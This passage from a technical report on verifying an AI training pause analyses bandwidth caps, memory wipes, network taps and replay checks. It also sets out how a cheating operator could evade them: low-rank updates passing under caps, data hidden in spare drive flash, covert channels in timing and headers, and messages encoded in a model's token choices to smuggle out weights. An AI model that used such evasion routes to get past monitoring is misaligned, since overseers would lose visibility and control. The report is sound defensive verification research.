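| 30 megabits per second | 3.75 | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 1.25 | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

At 100 megabits per second, the developer pays about three times as much as for a single large cluster. Cutting the connection speed by another factor of ten raises the cost ninetyfold, so a cap seems to become very effective below a fairly sharp threshold.

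A GB200 rack has about ten times the computing power of one of these clusters. Under a cap of 10 megabytes per second, it would have about as little bandwidth per unit of computing power as the clusters in the most expensive case. This suggests that the real slowdown could be well over tenfold. The comparison is loose, though, because each simulated cluster has a sixth of a rack's memory, and in the most expensive case the developer has to split each model between two clusters, which adds traffic.

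Rahman also extrapolates a long way, fitting the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, then applying them to as many as 250 times more replicas. The simulation assumes that the developer has enough fresh text, that no replica delays the others, and that nobody discovers the operation for two years. Rahman considers it well established that distributed training can cross the proposed thresholds, but says the exact figures are very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations.

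Rahman rejects bandwidth caps because governments could not impose them on ordinary internet customers. This objection doesn't apply to a declared data centre, where the verifier can put a limiter on every cable. For hidden clusters, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a companion post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends a limit on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory would have to register, however little computing power it had. Sixteen H100s hold exactly that much, and each cluster in Rahman's $31 million case holds 2,304 gigabytes.

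### Training that is mostly inference

All these calculations are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Rahman chose pretraining because it needs the most communication, and considers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning easier to spread over slow links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that their method may not stop reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, most racks only produce attempts at tasks. These attempts are text, so they can leave the rack under any cap that allows normal service. The cap matters when the developer updates the weights and needs to send them to the racks. At 10 megabytes per second and one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes 28 hours to arrive, so the racks would be using an outdated model much of the time. That would probably make their attempts less useful, but the developer could still train the model on them.

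Low-rank updates, best known from the fine-tuning method LoRA, would shorten the wait. A table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA keeps that table fixed and trains two thin ones, say 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, whose product is added to the original. Together the thin tables hold about 262,000 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original. If the same ratio held for a whole model with a trillion weights, an update at two bytes per number would be about 8 gigabytes and arrive in 13 minutes.

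Such an update can express only a limited range of changes to the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether it would be enough for pretraining, and whether reinforcement learning under a cap could produce large gains in ability. Until someone tests this, a verifier cannot assume that a cap that slows pretraining a hundredfold also stops a developer from improving an existing model. Regular memory wipes could make such improvement harder by erasing the updates a rack has accumulated, if the rack may reload only approved weights.

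## What does wiping a rack's memory add, and how long does it take?

A bandwidth cap limits how fast training progress can leave a rack, but progress can still build up inside for weeks. A memory wipe erases it. Afterwards, the prover may reload only files that both sides approved beforehand, such as the weights of a finished model. The verifier can check these files against hashes it already has. Any progress made since the last wipe survives only if it has already left over the capped link.

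### What gets through between wipes

The most data that can leave a rack before its next wipe is the bandwidth cap multiplied by the time between wipes. At 10 megabytes per second with hourly wipes, that is 36 gigabytes. By comparison, a full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is 1,000 gigabytes.

A cheat who compresses updates can stay within 36 gigabytes. At Covenant-72B's settings, an update is 27 gigabytes and takes 46 minutes to send. Restoring the cheat's progress after a wipe takes longer. The wiped rack holds only the approved model, so it must fetch the difference between that model and the cheat's over the same link. Each compressed update changes only a few of the weights, but different ones each time, so after many rounds nearly all of them have changed. Even at two bits per weight, the difference takes almost seven hours to arrive, so a rack wiped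 every six hours would be wiped again before the transfer finished. SparseLoCo's heavy compression also relies on saving the unsent remainder of each update for later ones, and the wipe deletes those remainders.

Regular wipes also affect training inside a single rack, which a cap alone does not. To continue a run, the rack has to send out its weights and running averages before each wipe and fetch them afterwards. With hourly wipes and a cap of 10 megabytes per second, it could send out and fetch back at most 18 gigabytes, and that would leave no time for training. At 8 bytes per weight, 18 gigabytes is the training state of a model with about 2 billion weights. Experiments that finish between wipes would be unaffected.

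Low-rank updates get through more easily. An 8-gigabyte update for a trillion-weight model takes 13 minutes to arrive and another 13 to send back, leaving 33 minutes of each hour for training. A rack that only produces attempts for a hidden cluster loses just the first 13 minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists wipes every few minutes as a requirement, which would limit the rack to transferring about 3 gigabytes between wipes. That is too little for the 8-gigabyte update but enough for a 2-gigabyte update with a quarter of the rank. These figures are only limits on how much data can pass, and nobody has published a training run under regular wipes that would show how much a model could learn from it.

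### Proof by filling

The verifier can't inspect a rack's memory directly, because the prover's software would produce the report. A proof of secure erasure instead requires the prover to fill all of the memory with data it can't compress. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. A prover that secretly kept a terabyte of old data has no room for a terabyte of the fill. If the verifier asks for a missing piece, the prover must recompute it or fetch it from another machine, and the time limit is supposed to prevent both.

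Computer scientists developed the method to clear malware from cheap connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces it to a 2010 protocol in which the verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that a version of this streaming method is secure no matter how fast a cheater can compute, because truly random data cannot be rebuilt from a shorter description.

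The drawback of streaming is the volume of data. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey estimates that filling a rack's memory and disks takes 500 terabytes of data. Sending that much takes two to three hours over a link of 400 gigabits per second. Under a cap of 10 megabytes per second it would take a year and a half, so the verifier would need a separate fast connection.

The rack can instead generate the fill itself from a short seed. This needs almost no bandwidth but a lot of computing, and the guarantee is weaker because anyone with the seed can rebuild the whole fill. The proof therefore works only if rebuilding a missing piece takes longer than the time limit.

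Gil-Pons and colleagues compared both approaches on three small microcontrollers that communicated with a laptop over Bluetooth. On the fastest chip, generating and proving 8 kilobytes of fill took 8.7 seconds, while streaming it took 29.7 seconds. On one of the slower chips, streaming 2 kilobytes took 6.8 seconds, while generating them took 31.1 seconds. So the better method depends on the speed of the link relative to the processor. The same comparison applies to a rack, although it has billions of times more memory than these tests erased.

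### Making every missing piece expensive

Suppose a rack filled its memory with a simple chain of values, each the hash of the one before. A cheater could keep every thousandth value, free 99.9% of the memory, and recompute any missing value with at most 999 hashes. A modern processor can do that in far less than a millisecond.

Bursuc and colleagues replace the chain with a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each node *v* has a label, which is the hash of the node's number and the labels of all the nodes with arrows into it:

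label(*v*) = H(*v*, label(*p*₁), …, label(*p*ₖ)).

The seed determines the hash function H. The rack works through the graph in order and keeps only a final set of *m* labels, which fills its memory.

The graph must be "depth-robust". This means that if a cheat stores *s* labels from anywhere in the graph, where *s* is less than *m*, at least *m* − *s* of the final labels still lie at the end of a path of at least γ nodes that contains none of the stored labels. If the verifier asks for one of those final labels, the cheat has to compute at least γ hashes. Each hash depends on the previous one, so extra processors can't compute them in parallel. The wipe is secure when *q*, the number of hashes a cheat can compute within the time limit, is less than γ.

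The construction starts with a single node. Each step builds a new graph from two copies of the previous one, adding a dense set of arrows (a "connector") from the first copy to the second. Paths that share no nodes link any group of nodes at the start of the connector to any equally large group at its end. A cheat who stores a few labels can therefore block only a few of these paths, so a long path through the first copy can still join a long path through the second.

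The rack can also compute the labels almost entirely "in place", by overwriting those it no longer needs, which matters because any extra working space would not be wiped. However, most of the computed labels are intermediate steps. By the paper's formula, a graph with 2ᵏ final labels takes (*k*² + *k* + 3) × 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 hashes. To fill 130 GiB (about 140 gigabytes) with 32-byte labels, a rack must compute 9.1 trillion labels and keep only 4.4 billion.

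### How many questions to ask

Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory that is hiding 6 kilobytes of malware. This leaves room for 94% of the labels, so the device has at most a 94% chance of answering one question in time, and about a 0.1% chance of answering 112 in a row.

The hidden share of a rack's memory could be much smaller. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 1 terabyte of main memory and 720 gigabytes of fast chip memory for each four-chip tray of its GB300 system, or about 31 terabytes for 72 chips. An 8-gigabyte update takes up 0.026% of that. To have a 99.9% chance of finding it, the verifier must ask about 27,000 questions, which takes 27 seconds at a millisecond each. If a 5% chance of exposure at each wipe is enough to deter the prover, the verifier needs only 200 questions.

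These numbers apply to what the paper calls a graph-restricted cheat, who may compress or scramble stored labels in any way but never guesses. Without that restriction, the proven bound is looser and loosens further as the memory grows, so the guarantee for a rack is much weaker than the example suggests. For 31 terabytes with 32-byte labels, the formula only rules out hiding more than about a fifth of the memory, or just over 6 terabytes. No known attack exploits this gap, and longer labels would narrow it.

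### Amodo's tests

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer with 2 gigabytes of memory and an attached solid-state drive. Operating systems normally prevent programs from writing to physical memory directly, and a program that overwrites the wrong part crashes the machine. The engineers therefore built a stripped-down version of Linux with the wiping program inside its core. The program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the memory and all of the drive.

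They then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. On its main processor, one hash function ran at 40.9 million hashes per second, so computing the 9.1 trillion labels for 130 GiB would take 61 hours. To shorten this, they split the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph, and filled them in parallel. Smaller graphs also require fewer intermediate labels for each label kept.

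The time limit determines how small the chunks can be. With a one-millisecond limit, a cheat could compute *q* = 40,900 hashes, so each chunk holds γ = 65,536 labels, the next power of two. samdorey projects from the H200 results that, with these settings, wiping one tray of a GB200 rack, excluding its disks, would take 2,565 seconds (43 minutes). The trays can work at the same time, so a whole rack should take about as long.

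The 43 minutes comes from a corrected analysis. The first published version ignored part of the requirement that the rack keep only labels that are hard to recompute, so a cheat could have discarded the easy ones and rebuilt them when asked. Even with the corrected settings, γ is only 1.6 times *q*, so a cheat with a processor 60% faster than the one Amodo measured could break the condition. Doubling γ would fix this and add only about an eighth to the work. The verifier could also shorten the time limit, since samdorey calls a millisecond a safe overestimate for modern networks.

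A millisecond gives a cheat ample time to fetch the answer from another machine. According to Cankaya, a processor reads its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds and can read another server's over a fast network in one or two microseconds. A timing device on the network could in principle detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration. A bandwidth cap wouldn't prevent the fetching, because each answer is only 32 bytes.

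The verifier therefore has to block all of the rack's communication during the wipe, except with the verifier itself. It must also wipe all the trays in a rack at the same time, since they could otherwise pass data to each other over their fast internal links. With the racks disconnected from each other, the verifier could wipe them one at a time while the rest of the site keeps serving users.

### Disks

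Wiping disks takes far longer. The drive Amodo tested held 1 terabyte and had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. It slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to write the full terabyte, an average of roughly 170 megabytes per second. From this, samdorey estimates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours to wipe.

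That estimate assumes one slow drive's speed and no parallel writing, so it is probably too pessimistic. NVIDIA's GB300 tray has more storage, with eight 4-terabyte drives for cached data and a 2-terabyte boot drive. If all the drives wrote at once, even at the test drive's average speed, they would finish in under seven hours. At a sustained 4,000 megabytes per second each, they would take 17 minutes. But frequent wipes would wear the drives out, because flash memory tolerates a limited number of writes.

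Overwriting a drive also does not prove that the old data is gone. A solid-state drive has spare flash, hidden from the computer, to replace worn-out cells. *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from the storage industry's trade association, SNIA, warns that physical copies can survive an ordinary overwrite. Drives have a "Sanitize" command that covers every physical location, but the drive's own software carries it out, and a prover could replace that software.

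This spare flash explains why figures for the unwiped memory range from less than 1 GiB to more than 100 terabytes per rack. samdorey's target of less than 1 GiB is for what remains after engineers shrink the operating system, and they still have to reduce the space that the chips' drivers take up. The figure above 100 terabytes comes from scaling Amodo's estimates of unwipeable storage up to a whole rack, and includes reserve flash that a prover could reach by rewriting the drives' software. With the drives in place, a determined prover could hide several copies of a trillion-weight model's full training state, at 8 to 16 terabytes each, so the wipe would achieve very little. Without the drives, around a gigabyte could remain unwiped, but if that means a gigabyte per tray, a rack could still hide two 8-gigabyte low-rank updates.

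### The cost in lost service

A rack can't serve users while it is being wiped. The table shows the capacity lost with Amodo's figure of 43 minutes per wipe and with a 10-minute wipe, which the faster method described below may make possible. The interval runs from the start of one wipe to the start of the next.

| Time between wipes | Most data out at 10 MB per second | Capacity lost to a 43-minute wipe | Capacity lost to a 10-minute wipe |
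|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 864 GB | 3% | 0.7% |
| 6 hours | 216 GB | 12% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 36 GB | 72% | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 3 GB | Impossible | Impossible |

Reloading the approved model adds less than a minute if a trusted server sends it at full speed. The wipe also deletes the KV caches of all ongoing conversations, so the rack has to process those conversations again.

If each wipe takes 43 minutes, an operator could be expected to accept about one every six hours at most. Wiping that often seems enough to stop racks from reloading a secretly trained trillion-weight model, but not from reloading a low-rank update. If the disks stay in the rack and a wipe takes 24 hours, a rack wiped once a month loses 3% of its capacity. It could send out 26 terabytes between wipes, so monthly wipes would barely hinder training.

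The verifier can also tighten the cap, because the most data that can escape between wipes is the cap multiplied by the interval. At 2 megabytes per second with a daily wipe, up to 173 gigabytes can escape, compared with 216 gigabytes at 10 megabytes per second with a wipe every six hours. The tighter cap is probably less disruptive for a rack that serves only text, because its answers need about 1.4 megabytes per second. A rack that produces images or video needs the looser cap and so more frequent wipes.

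### Ways to wipe faster

Moving the disks out of the racks would be the most useful change. The trays would start up over the network, as the Raspberry Pi did, and fetch approved files from a shared server. Any other storage would be on the other side of the bandwidth cap. This would remove the 24-hour wait and the spare flash. Operators would lose the fast local storage they use for cached data, and samdorey leaves open how a data centre designed this way would work.

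Once the disks are gone, streaming becomes attractive again. A memory server run by the verifier could send 31 terabytes of random data over one 400-gigabit link in about ten minutes, whereas Amodo projects that generating the data would take four times as long. Several links, or the disused backend cables, could shorten this further. Streaming would also avoid the narrow margin between *q* and γ and the weaker guarantee against unrestricted cheats. But the cables would need careful control, because a fast connection between racks would defeat the cap. Nobody has built such a server for an AI rack.

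Amodo plans to investigate partial wipes, which would overwrite only some of the memory each time. A cheat can move data out of the part about to be wiped. One solution might be to leave the approved model in place and treat it as part of the fill. The verifier would ask for random pieces of both the model's weights and the noise, and only the rest of the memory would need new data. Cankaya describes timed questions about data the prover claims to hold, but says that a protocol flexible enough for near-normal operation does not yet exist.

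Cutting the power may be the quickest method, because a rack's working memory needs electricity to keep its contents. But the data fades gradually, and more slowly when the memory is cold, so the power would have to stay off until the data is gone. The verifier would also have to physically inspect the rack for hidden batteries or flash chips that could preserve data. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey lists wiping it among the problems still to solve.

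## What do network taps record, and what do they cost?

Unlike a bandwidth cap or a memory wipe, a network tap doesn't slow training, even of a forbidden model. It records the traffic on a cable for the verifier, and it deters cheating only if the verifier later uses that record to check what the prover says the chips did.

### Splitting light or resending it

Links longer than a few metres usually carry data as flashes of laser light in a glass fibre. A passive tap is a splitter, which in its simplest form is two fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no electronics and adds practically no delay, but the light it diverts is lost to the main link. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* considers splitters that divert 10% or 5% of the light. Fast links have little light to spare, so across a large data centre even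 a 10% splitter would noticeably raise the number of failed links. A 5% splitter takes less light from the main link but gives the tap's receiver a weaker signal.

Splitters work best on single-mode fibre, which has a core so narrow that light can take only one path through it. Many short links use cheaper multimode fibre, which tolerates less signal loss and has no suitable amplifier for the weakened copy. To convert these links to single-mode, operators would have to replace both the fibre and the transceivers, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. The industry is already moving towards single-mode fibre for other reasons.

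An active tap receives the whole signal, turns it into bits, copies them and sends them on with a new laser. This adds delay, and if the device breaks, the link goes down. But the tap can also change the traffic, which makes it useful against hidden messages.

The chips inside a rack mostly communicate over copper, which a splitter can't tap. On the newest, fastest links, a copper signal can arrive with only about a thirty-thousandth of its original power, so a tap needs the same elaborate signal processing as a normal receiver. The maker of the rack's switches could add a copying port to the switch chip, or engineers could insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends the signal, delaying it by about 60 nanoseconds or more each time. Cankaya expects either approach to need the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation before production.

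### The path of one packet

When a chatbot's answer leaves the data centre, the network carries it in packets. Each packet has a payload, which holds a piece of the answer, and headers, which hold addresses, sequence numbers and other delivery information. The tap copies each packet and hashes its payload, usually together with the payloads of neighbouring packets. It signs the hash with a secret key, to show that the hash came from this device, and sends the signed hash to the verifier over a separate fibre.

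The record must also include the time. In the research note on taps, the tap adds a timestamp. In Cankaya's later system overview, the prover and verifier each note when the hash arrives instead, because the last digits of a very precise timestamp could carry a hidden message. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every hash. The prover compares these with hashes computed from its own data to check that the tap has sent the verifier nothing else.

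The prover keeps the content and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. When the verifier later picks hashes to check, an isolated group of computers hashes the content again and repeats the work. If the content is missing or gives a different hash, the prover fails the check.

The verifier doesn't need to check many records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. That chance is the same however much traffic the site produces.

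### Which bytes to hash

A single changed bit gives a completely different hash, so the prover must be able to reproduce exactly the bytes the tap hashed. Headers make this difficult because they contain random values that operators don't normally keep. The tap can hash only the payloads, or the prover can store the headers too, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the storage needed.

The boundaries between packets also matter, because an operating system may cut the same answer into packets differently each time. Cankaya says that special networking software can produce identical packets on every run, citing research that was still unpublished in June 2026. Amodo Design says the most important open question in its work on hashing is what to hash and how to make it reproducible.

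The two sides must also agree on how many packets go into one hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If the model writes an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the prover must supply both prompts. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each check, so with one hash per month, a check would require repeating a month of work.

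Very small groups would also let the verifier guess users' conversations. With one token per hash, the verifier would only have to try the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. A single chip as fast as those that mine Bitcoin could make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, it could recover about seven consecutive tokens from one hash. The paper therefore recommends at least ten tokens per hash, and hashing packets in groups of 100 would remove the problem.

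### Encrypted traffic

Traffic from the internet arrives encrypted. The tap can hash it in that form, but the prover then has to keep the keys as well as the content. Cankaya and colleagues propose an easier option, which is to put the tap behind the gateway where the operator decrypts the traffic. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the prover can store each session's key and give it to the checking computers after the session ends. A prover who chose the keys freely could hide messages in them, so the prover and verifier may have to generate them together.

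Trusted execution environments are harder to deal with because these protected areas of a chip hide data and keys even from the machine's operator, so the prover has no keys to hand over. According to Cankaya, Nvidia is extending this protection to the links between chips, while Google, Amazon and AMD leave theirs unencrypted. Encryption may become more common, since the Ultra Ethernet networking standard builds security into how clusters transport data (Semiconductor Engineering, *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*). The verifier could insist that tapped links stay unencrypted, but operators would then lose a defence against intruders and dishonest staff.

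### Taps at the edge of the building

All the costs below are paper estimates from Cankaya's research note, expressed as shares of the data centre's total cost. A "unit" is a group of 256 Nvidia Hopper chips in 32 servers.

| Placement | What the tap records | What it misses | Added delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Prompts, answers, commands, files | Everything the chips send each other | 10–100 milliseconds | Under 0.01% |
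| Storage network | Models and data loaded, progress saved | Extra use of a model already loaded | Practically none | 0.3–0.5% |
| Compute network between units | Samples of gradients and other intermediate results | Training inside one unit | Practically none | About 0.2% |
| Compute network inside units | Samples of traffic between servers or racks | Copper links inside racks | Practically none | Up to 1.5% |
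| Copper inside racks | Traffic between neighbouring chips | Traffic on untapped links | 60 nanoseconds or more per retimer | No estimate |

The edge estimate starts from DeepSeek's report that a server of eight chips generates about 14,800 tokens per second. If 26 of a unit's 32 servers generate answers while the other six process prompts, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Chat services often send each token separately, wrapped in about 250 bytes of labels, so the unit sends 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits. (With this packaging, the traffic would exceed a cap of 10 megabytes per second per rack, so the operator would have to add the labels outside the cap.)

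Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has 200,000 chips in units of this type. Together they would send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to leave room for other traffic, then adds up the parts needed to handle 60 terabits per second:

150 processors × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000.

The parts would cost about 0.01% of the data centre's estimated cost of $9.3 billion. The processors are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The hundredfold margin is a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what real AI data centres send. The cost estimate leaves out the guards, cameras and enclosures needed to stop the prover from running another cable around the tap, which would probably cost more than the parts.

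Storing the records could also cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips could produce 1,260 petabytes of packaged answers a year, which would fill €22.5 million of hard drives. That is roughly half a per cent of the data centre's cost, at Colossus 1's cost per chip. The prover could avoid most of this expense by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the labels later. Retention is a more lasting problem, because some services promise customers not to keep conversations, and the prover would have to keep them for as long as the verifier might ask for them.

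Every instruction to the chips and every result has to pass through the edge. If the verifier could account for all of that traffic, a cheat could not take a secretly trained model out of the building or openly sell access to it. But an edge tap does not record any of the training itself.

### Taps inside the data centre

Taps on the storage network, which connects the chips to the disks, could detect a server loading an undeclared model or saving the progress of a training run. This traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's storage system, for example, averages about 3 gigabytes per second but peaks at about 40. Cankaya therefore proposes sharing the hashing equipment between several units, which would require the prover to avoid running all its storage links at full speed at once. The parts would cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a $12 million unit. Replacing unsuitable transceivers would add about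 $40,000, bringing the total to 0.6% to 0.8% of the unit's cost.

The compute network carries far more data. In the example, each unit has 256 fibres to other units, with a combined capacity of about 205 terabits per second in both directions. That is too much to store, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre and recording random samples. An optical switch, which redirects light without turning it into bits, would connect one fibre at a time to an FPGA. Recording 0.01% of the traffic means handling about 20 gigabits per second. The switch, the FPGA and the smaller parts cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2%.

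Sparse sampling is enough to catch a long training run. If gradients from forbidden training occupy the links only 1% of the time and the tap takes one random sample a minute, the chance that all 1,440 samples in a day miss them is less than one in a million. But the samples are only blocks of numbers, so the prover would have to label each transfer with the job, layer and training step it belongs to. A dishonest prover could label gradients as something innocent, but the verifier would detect this by repeating that part of the declared work. The repeated numbers may differ slightly from the originals, and even a slight difference would change a hash completely, so the taps may have to store the sampled numbers themselves.

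These taps miss any training that stays within a single pod or rack. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own AI chips into one pod, so a whole frontier training run might stay inside it. Racks are growing too. Nvidia's planned 576-chip system may have enough memory to train today's frontier models on its own, but it would probably be too slow, although Cankaya warns that it could do so. Even a rack 20 times as fast as a GB200 rack would need more than five years for a frontier run.

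The supply of optical switches also limits taps inside the data centre. At one switch per 256 chips, covering the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take about 78,000 switches. Forecasts that Cankaya cites put production at about 10,000 in 2023 and over 50,000 in 2029, though a later forecast is higher. Cankaya would therefore tap the edge first, the storage network over the following months, and the compute network over several years.

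### How fast the prototypes run

Amodo Design built the hashing part of a tap from an ordinary server with a 32-core processor and a 400-gigabit network card. When a second machine sent it packets of 1,500 bytes or more, the server hashed all of them at close to the full 400 gigabits per second. It couldn't keep up with 64-byte packets, which a full link would carry at 595 million per second. The processor could hash fast enough when the data was already in its memory, so most of the delay came from handling each packet as it arrived.

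The engineers also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, the type of network processor that can enforce a bandwidth cap. It could hash only about 162 gigabits per second because every packet had to pass through the device's memory twice.

The two fastest methods for fingerprinting traffic at 400 gigabits per second, AES-GMAC and SipHash, are keyed hashes, which depend on a secret key. If only the verifier has the key, the prover can't recompute the hashes to check that the tap isn't leaking data. If the prover has it too, the fingerprints no longer commit the prover to the original data, because anyone with an AES-GMAC key can construct different data with the same fingerprint. SipHash wasn't designed to resist someone who knows the key either. BLAKE3, the one method tested that is secure without a secret key, reached 400 gigabits per second only with 9,000-byte packets.

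Amodo Design acknowledges that a server for every link would be far too bulky for a network with more than 10,000 links. However, a server at the edge of a building might be enough. At 0.77 gigabits per second for each unit of 256 chips, one 400-gigabit server could cover the text from about 130,000 chips, if the operator packed the answers into large packets.

Amodo Design plans to try an FPGA next. Cankaya estimates that a mid-range model costing about $4,000 could hash 400 gigabits per second using less than a quarter of its circuits. It would use SHA-3, which needs no key. Outside AI, the German stock exchange already uses 60 FPGA taps to record trading traffic. FETA's *Results and deployment* reports that an FPGA traffic monitor ran on a pair of 100-gigabit links in a live research network, and that a 400-gigabit version passed laboratory tests. Neither the exchange's taps nor FETA's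 monitors were built to withstand a hostile government that controls the building.

Ulyssean, founded in 2025, builds software and hardware for AI data centres, according to the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, but it doesn't appear to have published measured speeds for a tap. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* may lead to a tougher test. It proposes installing monitoring devices around 16 working H100 chips and publishing the results of an independent team's attacks on the devices.

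### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing the payloads doesn't stop a prover from sending messages by other means. A server could send a packet slightly early for a 1 and slightly late for a 0. It could vary a property of the light that the tap's receiver ignores, such as its polarisation. It could also use headers. The sender of a request can choose its port number fairly freely, and choosing between 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit. At 1,000 requests per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day.

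Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to block these hidden channels at the edge of the building. It decodes each packet into bits and retransmits it with its own laser, so any extra signal in the light is lost. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing. It overwrites every header field that the sender could choose freely and keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.

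Some of these fields can be set to zero, but others have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connections. The prover and verifier choose the unpredictable values with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's machine picks a random number and commits to it with a hash. After both have committed, they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Neither side can control the result, because each must commit before seeing the other's number. The machines prepare these values in advance and use them in a fixed order, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip.

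The only parts of the device that both sides have to trust are optical ones, such as splitters, which contain no logic and which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Splitters give both sides a copy of the cleaned traffic, so each can check that the headers contain the agreed values. The verifier supplies the processor that hashes the payloads, and the prover recomputes the hashes on its own machine. The prover also resends the hashes on a fixed schedule, to keep the verifier's processor from leaking secrets through their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover passed the hashes on unchanged. If the two sides' machines get different results, one of them has to raise an alarm, and Cankaya says securing the alarm channel against a hostile state is still an open problem.

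Nobody has built the complete device. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly a twentieth of the expected traffic from one 256-chip unit. Earlier, researchers at Rice University used a reprogrammed network switch to clean headers and timing at 100 gigabits per second, but their design assumes that everyone trusts the switch. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

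### What still gets through

The Secure Gateway Device doesn't restrict hidden messages going into the data centre, since a user's prompt can contain anything, and some hidden messages also get out. The number of packets released in each 10-millisecond window could carry up to 19 bits, or about 1,900 bits per second on a 100-gigabit link. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. Fixing both the number and the order removes most of this capacity. A prover could also fake hardware failures and signal by where an answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this conveys only about a thousand bits a day from 200,000 chips.

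The largest leak is through the model's answers. A model chooses each token partly at random, so a cheat can encode a message in the choices. Rerunning the computation exposes most such tampering, but small numerical differences between runs can still hide about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each generate 2,000 tokens per second and the cheat controls every answer, the leak is 40 megabits per second. At that rate, the cheat could send out a one-terabyte model, stolen or secretly trained, in a little over two days.

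Cankaya's research note estimates a far lower rate, about 100 bits per second, for an edge with tight rules on what may leave. At that rate, the same model would take about 2,500 years to get out. Cankaya calls these figures informed guesses. The estimated rate seems to be lower mainly because Cankaya assumes the verifier can work out exactly what each answer should have been.

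## Can a sample of the work be repeated exactly enough to check it?

The hashes from a network tap let a verifier confirm what data passed along a cable, but they don't show which computation produced it. To find out, the verifier selects hashes at random and has an isolated group of computers, the replay server, repeat the work behind them. To check a chatbot's answer this way, the verifier needs a record of the prompt, the answer, details of the model and software, and the seed, the number the software used to generate the randomness in its token choices.

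The replay server can feed the prompt and the recorded answer to the model together and get the model's prediction at every position in a single forward pass, rather than generating the answer again one token at a time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. An early mismatch also doesn't affect later comparisons, because the model predicts each token from the recorded text before it.

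### How small the sample can be

Suppose the verifier checks each record with probability *s*, and the prover has falsified *k* records. Each false record escapes the sample with probability 1 − *s*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The chance that the verifier picks at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a replay server has 1% of the data centre's computing power and runs ten times less efficiently, perhaps because nobody has tuned the prover's software for its chips, it can repeat 0.1% of the work, so *s* is 0.001. The verifier then has a 63% chance of catching a prover with 1,000 false records, and a 95% chance of catching one with 3,000. This chance depends almost entirely on *s* × *k*, the number of false records the verifier can expect to draw, and is 95% when that number is three.

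A few thousand false records are of little use to a cheat. The average answer on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, is about 600 tokens long, or 1.2 kilobytes at two bytes per token. Replacing 3,000 answers with smuggled data would therefore get 3.6 megabytes out. Sending one 27-gigabyte update for a trillion-weight model, compressed as in Covenant-72B, would take 22.5 million false answers. A 0.1% sample would contain about 22,500 of them, and a sample of one record in a million would still contain about 22. The replay server could therefore be much smaller than 1% of the site.

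All of this assumes that false records fail the check and honest ones pass. If replay exposes a false record only half the time, the effective sampling rate is *s*/2, which a larger sample easily offsets. Honest records that fail are a bigger problem, because a mismatch then no longer proves that a record is false.

### Why the same calculation gives different results

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

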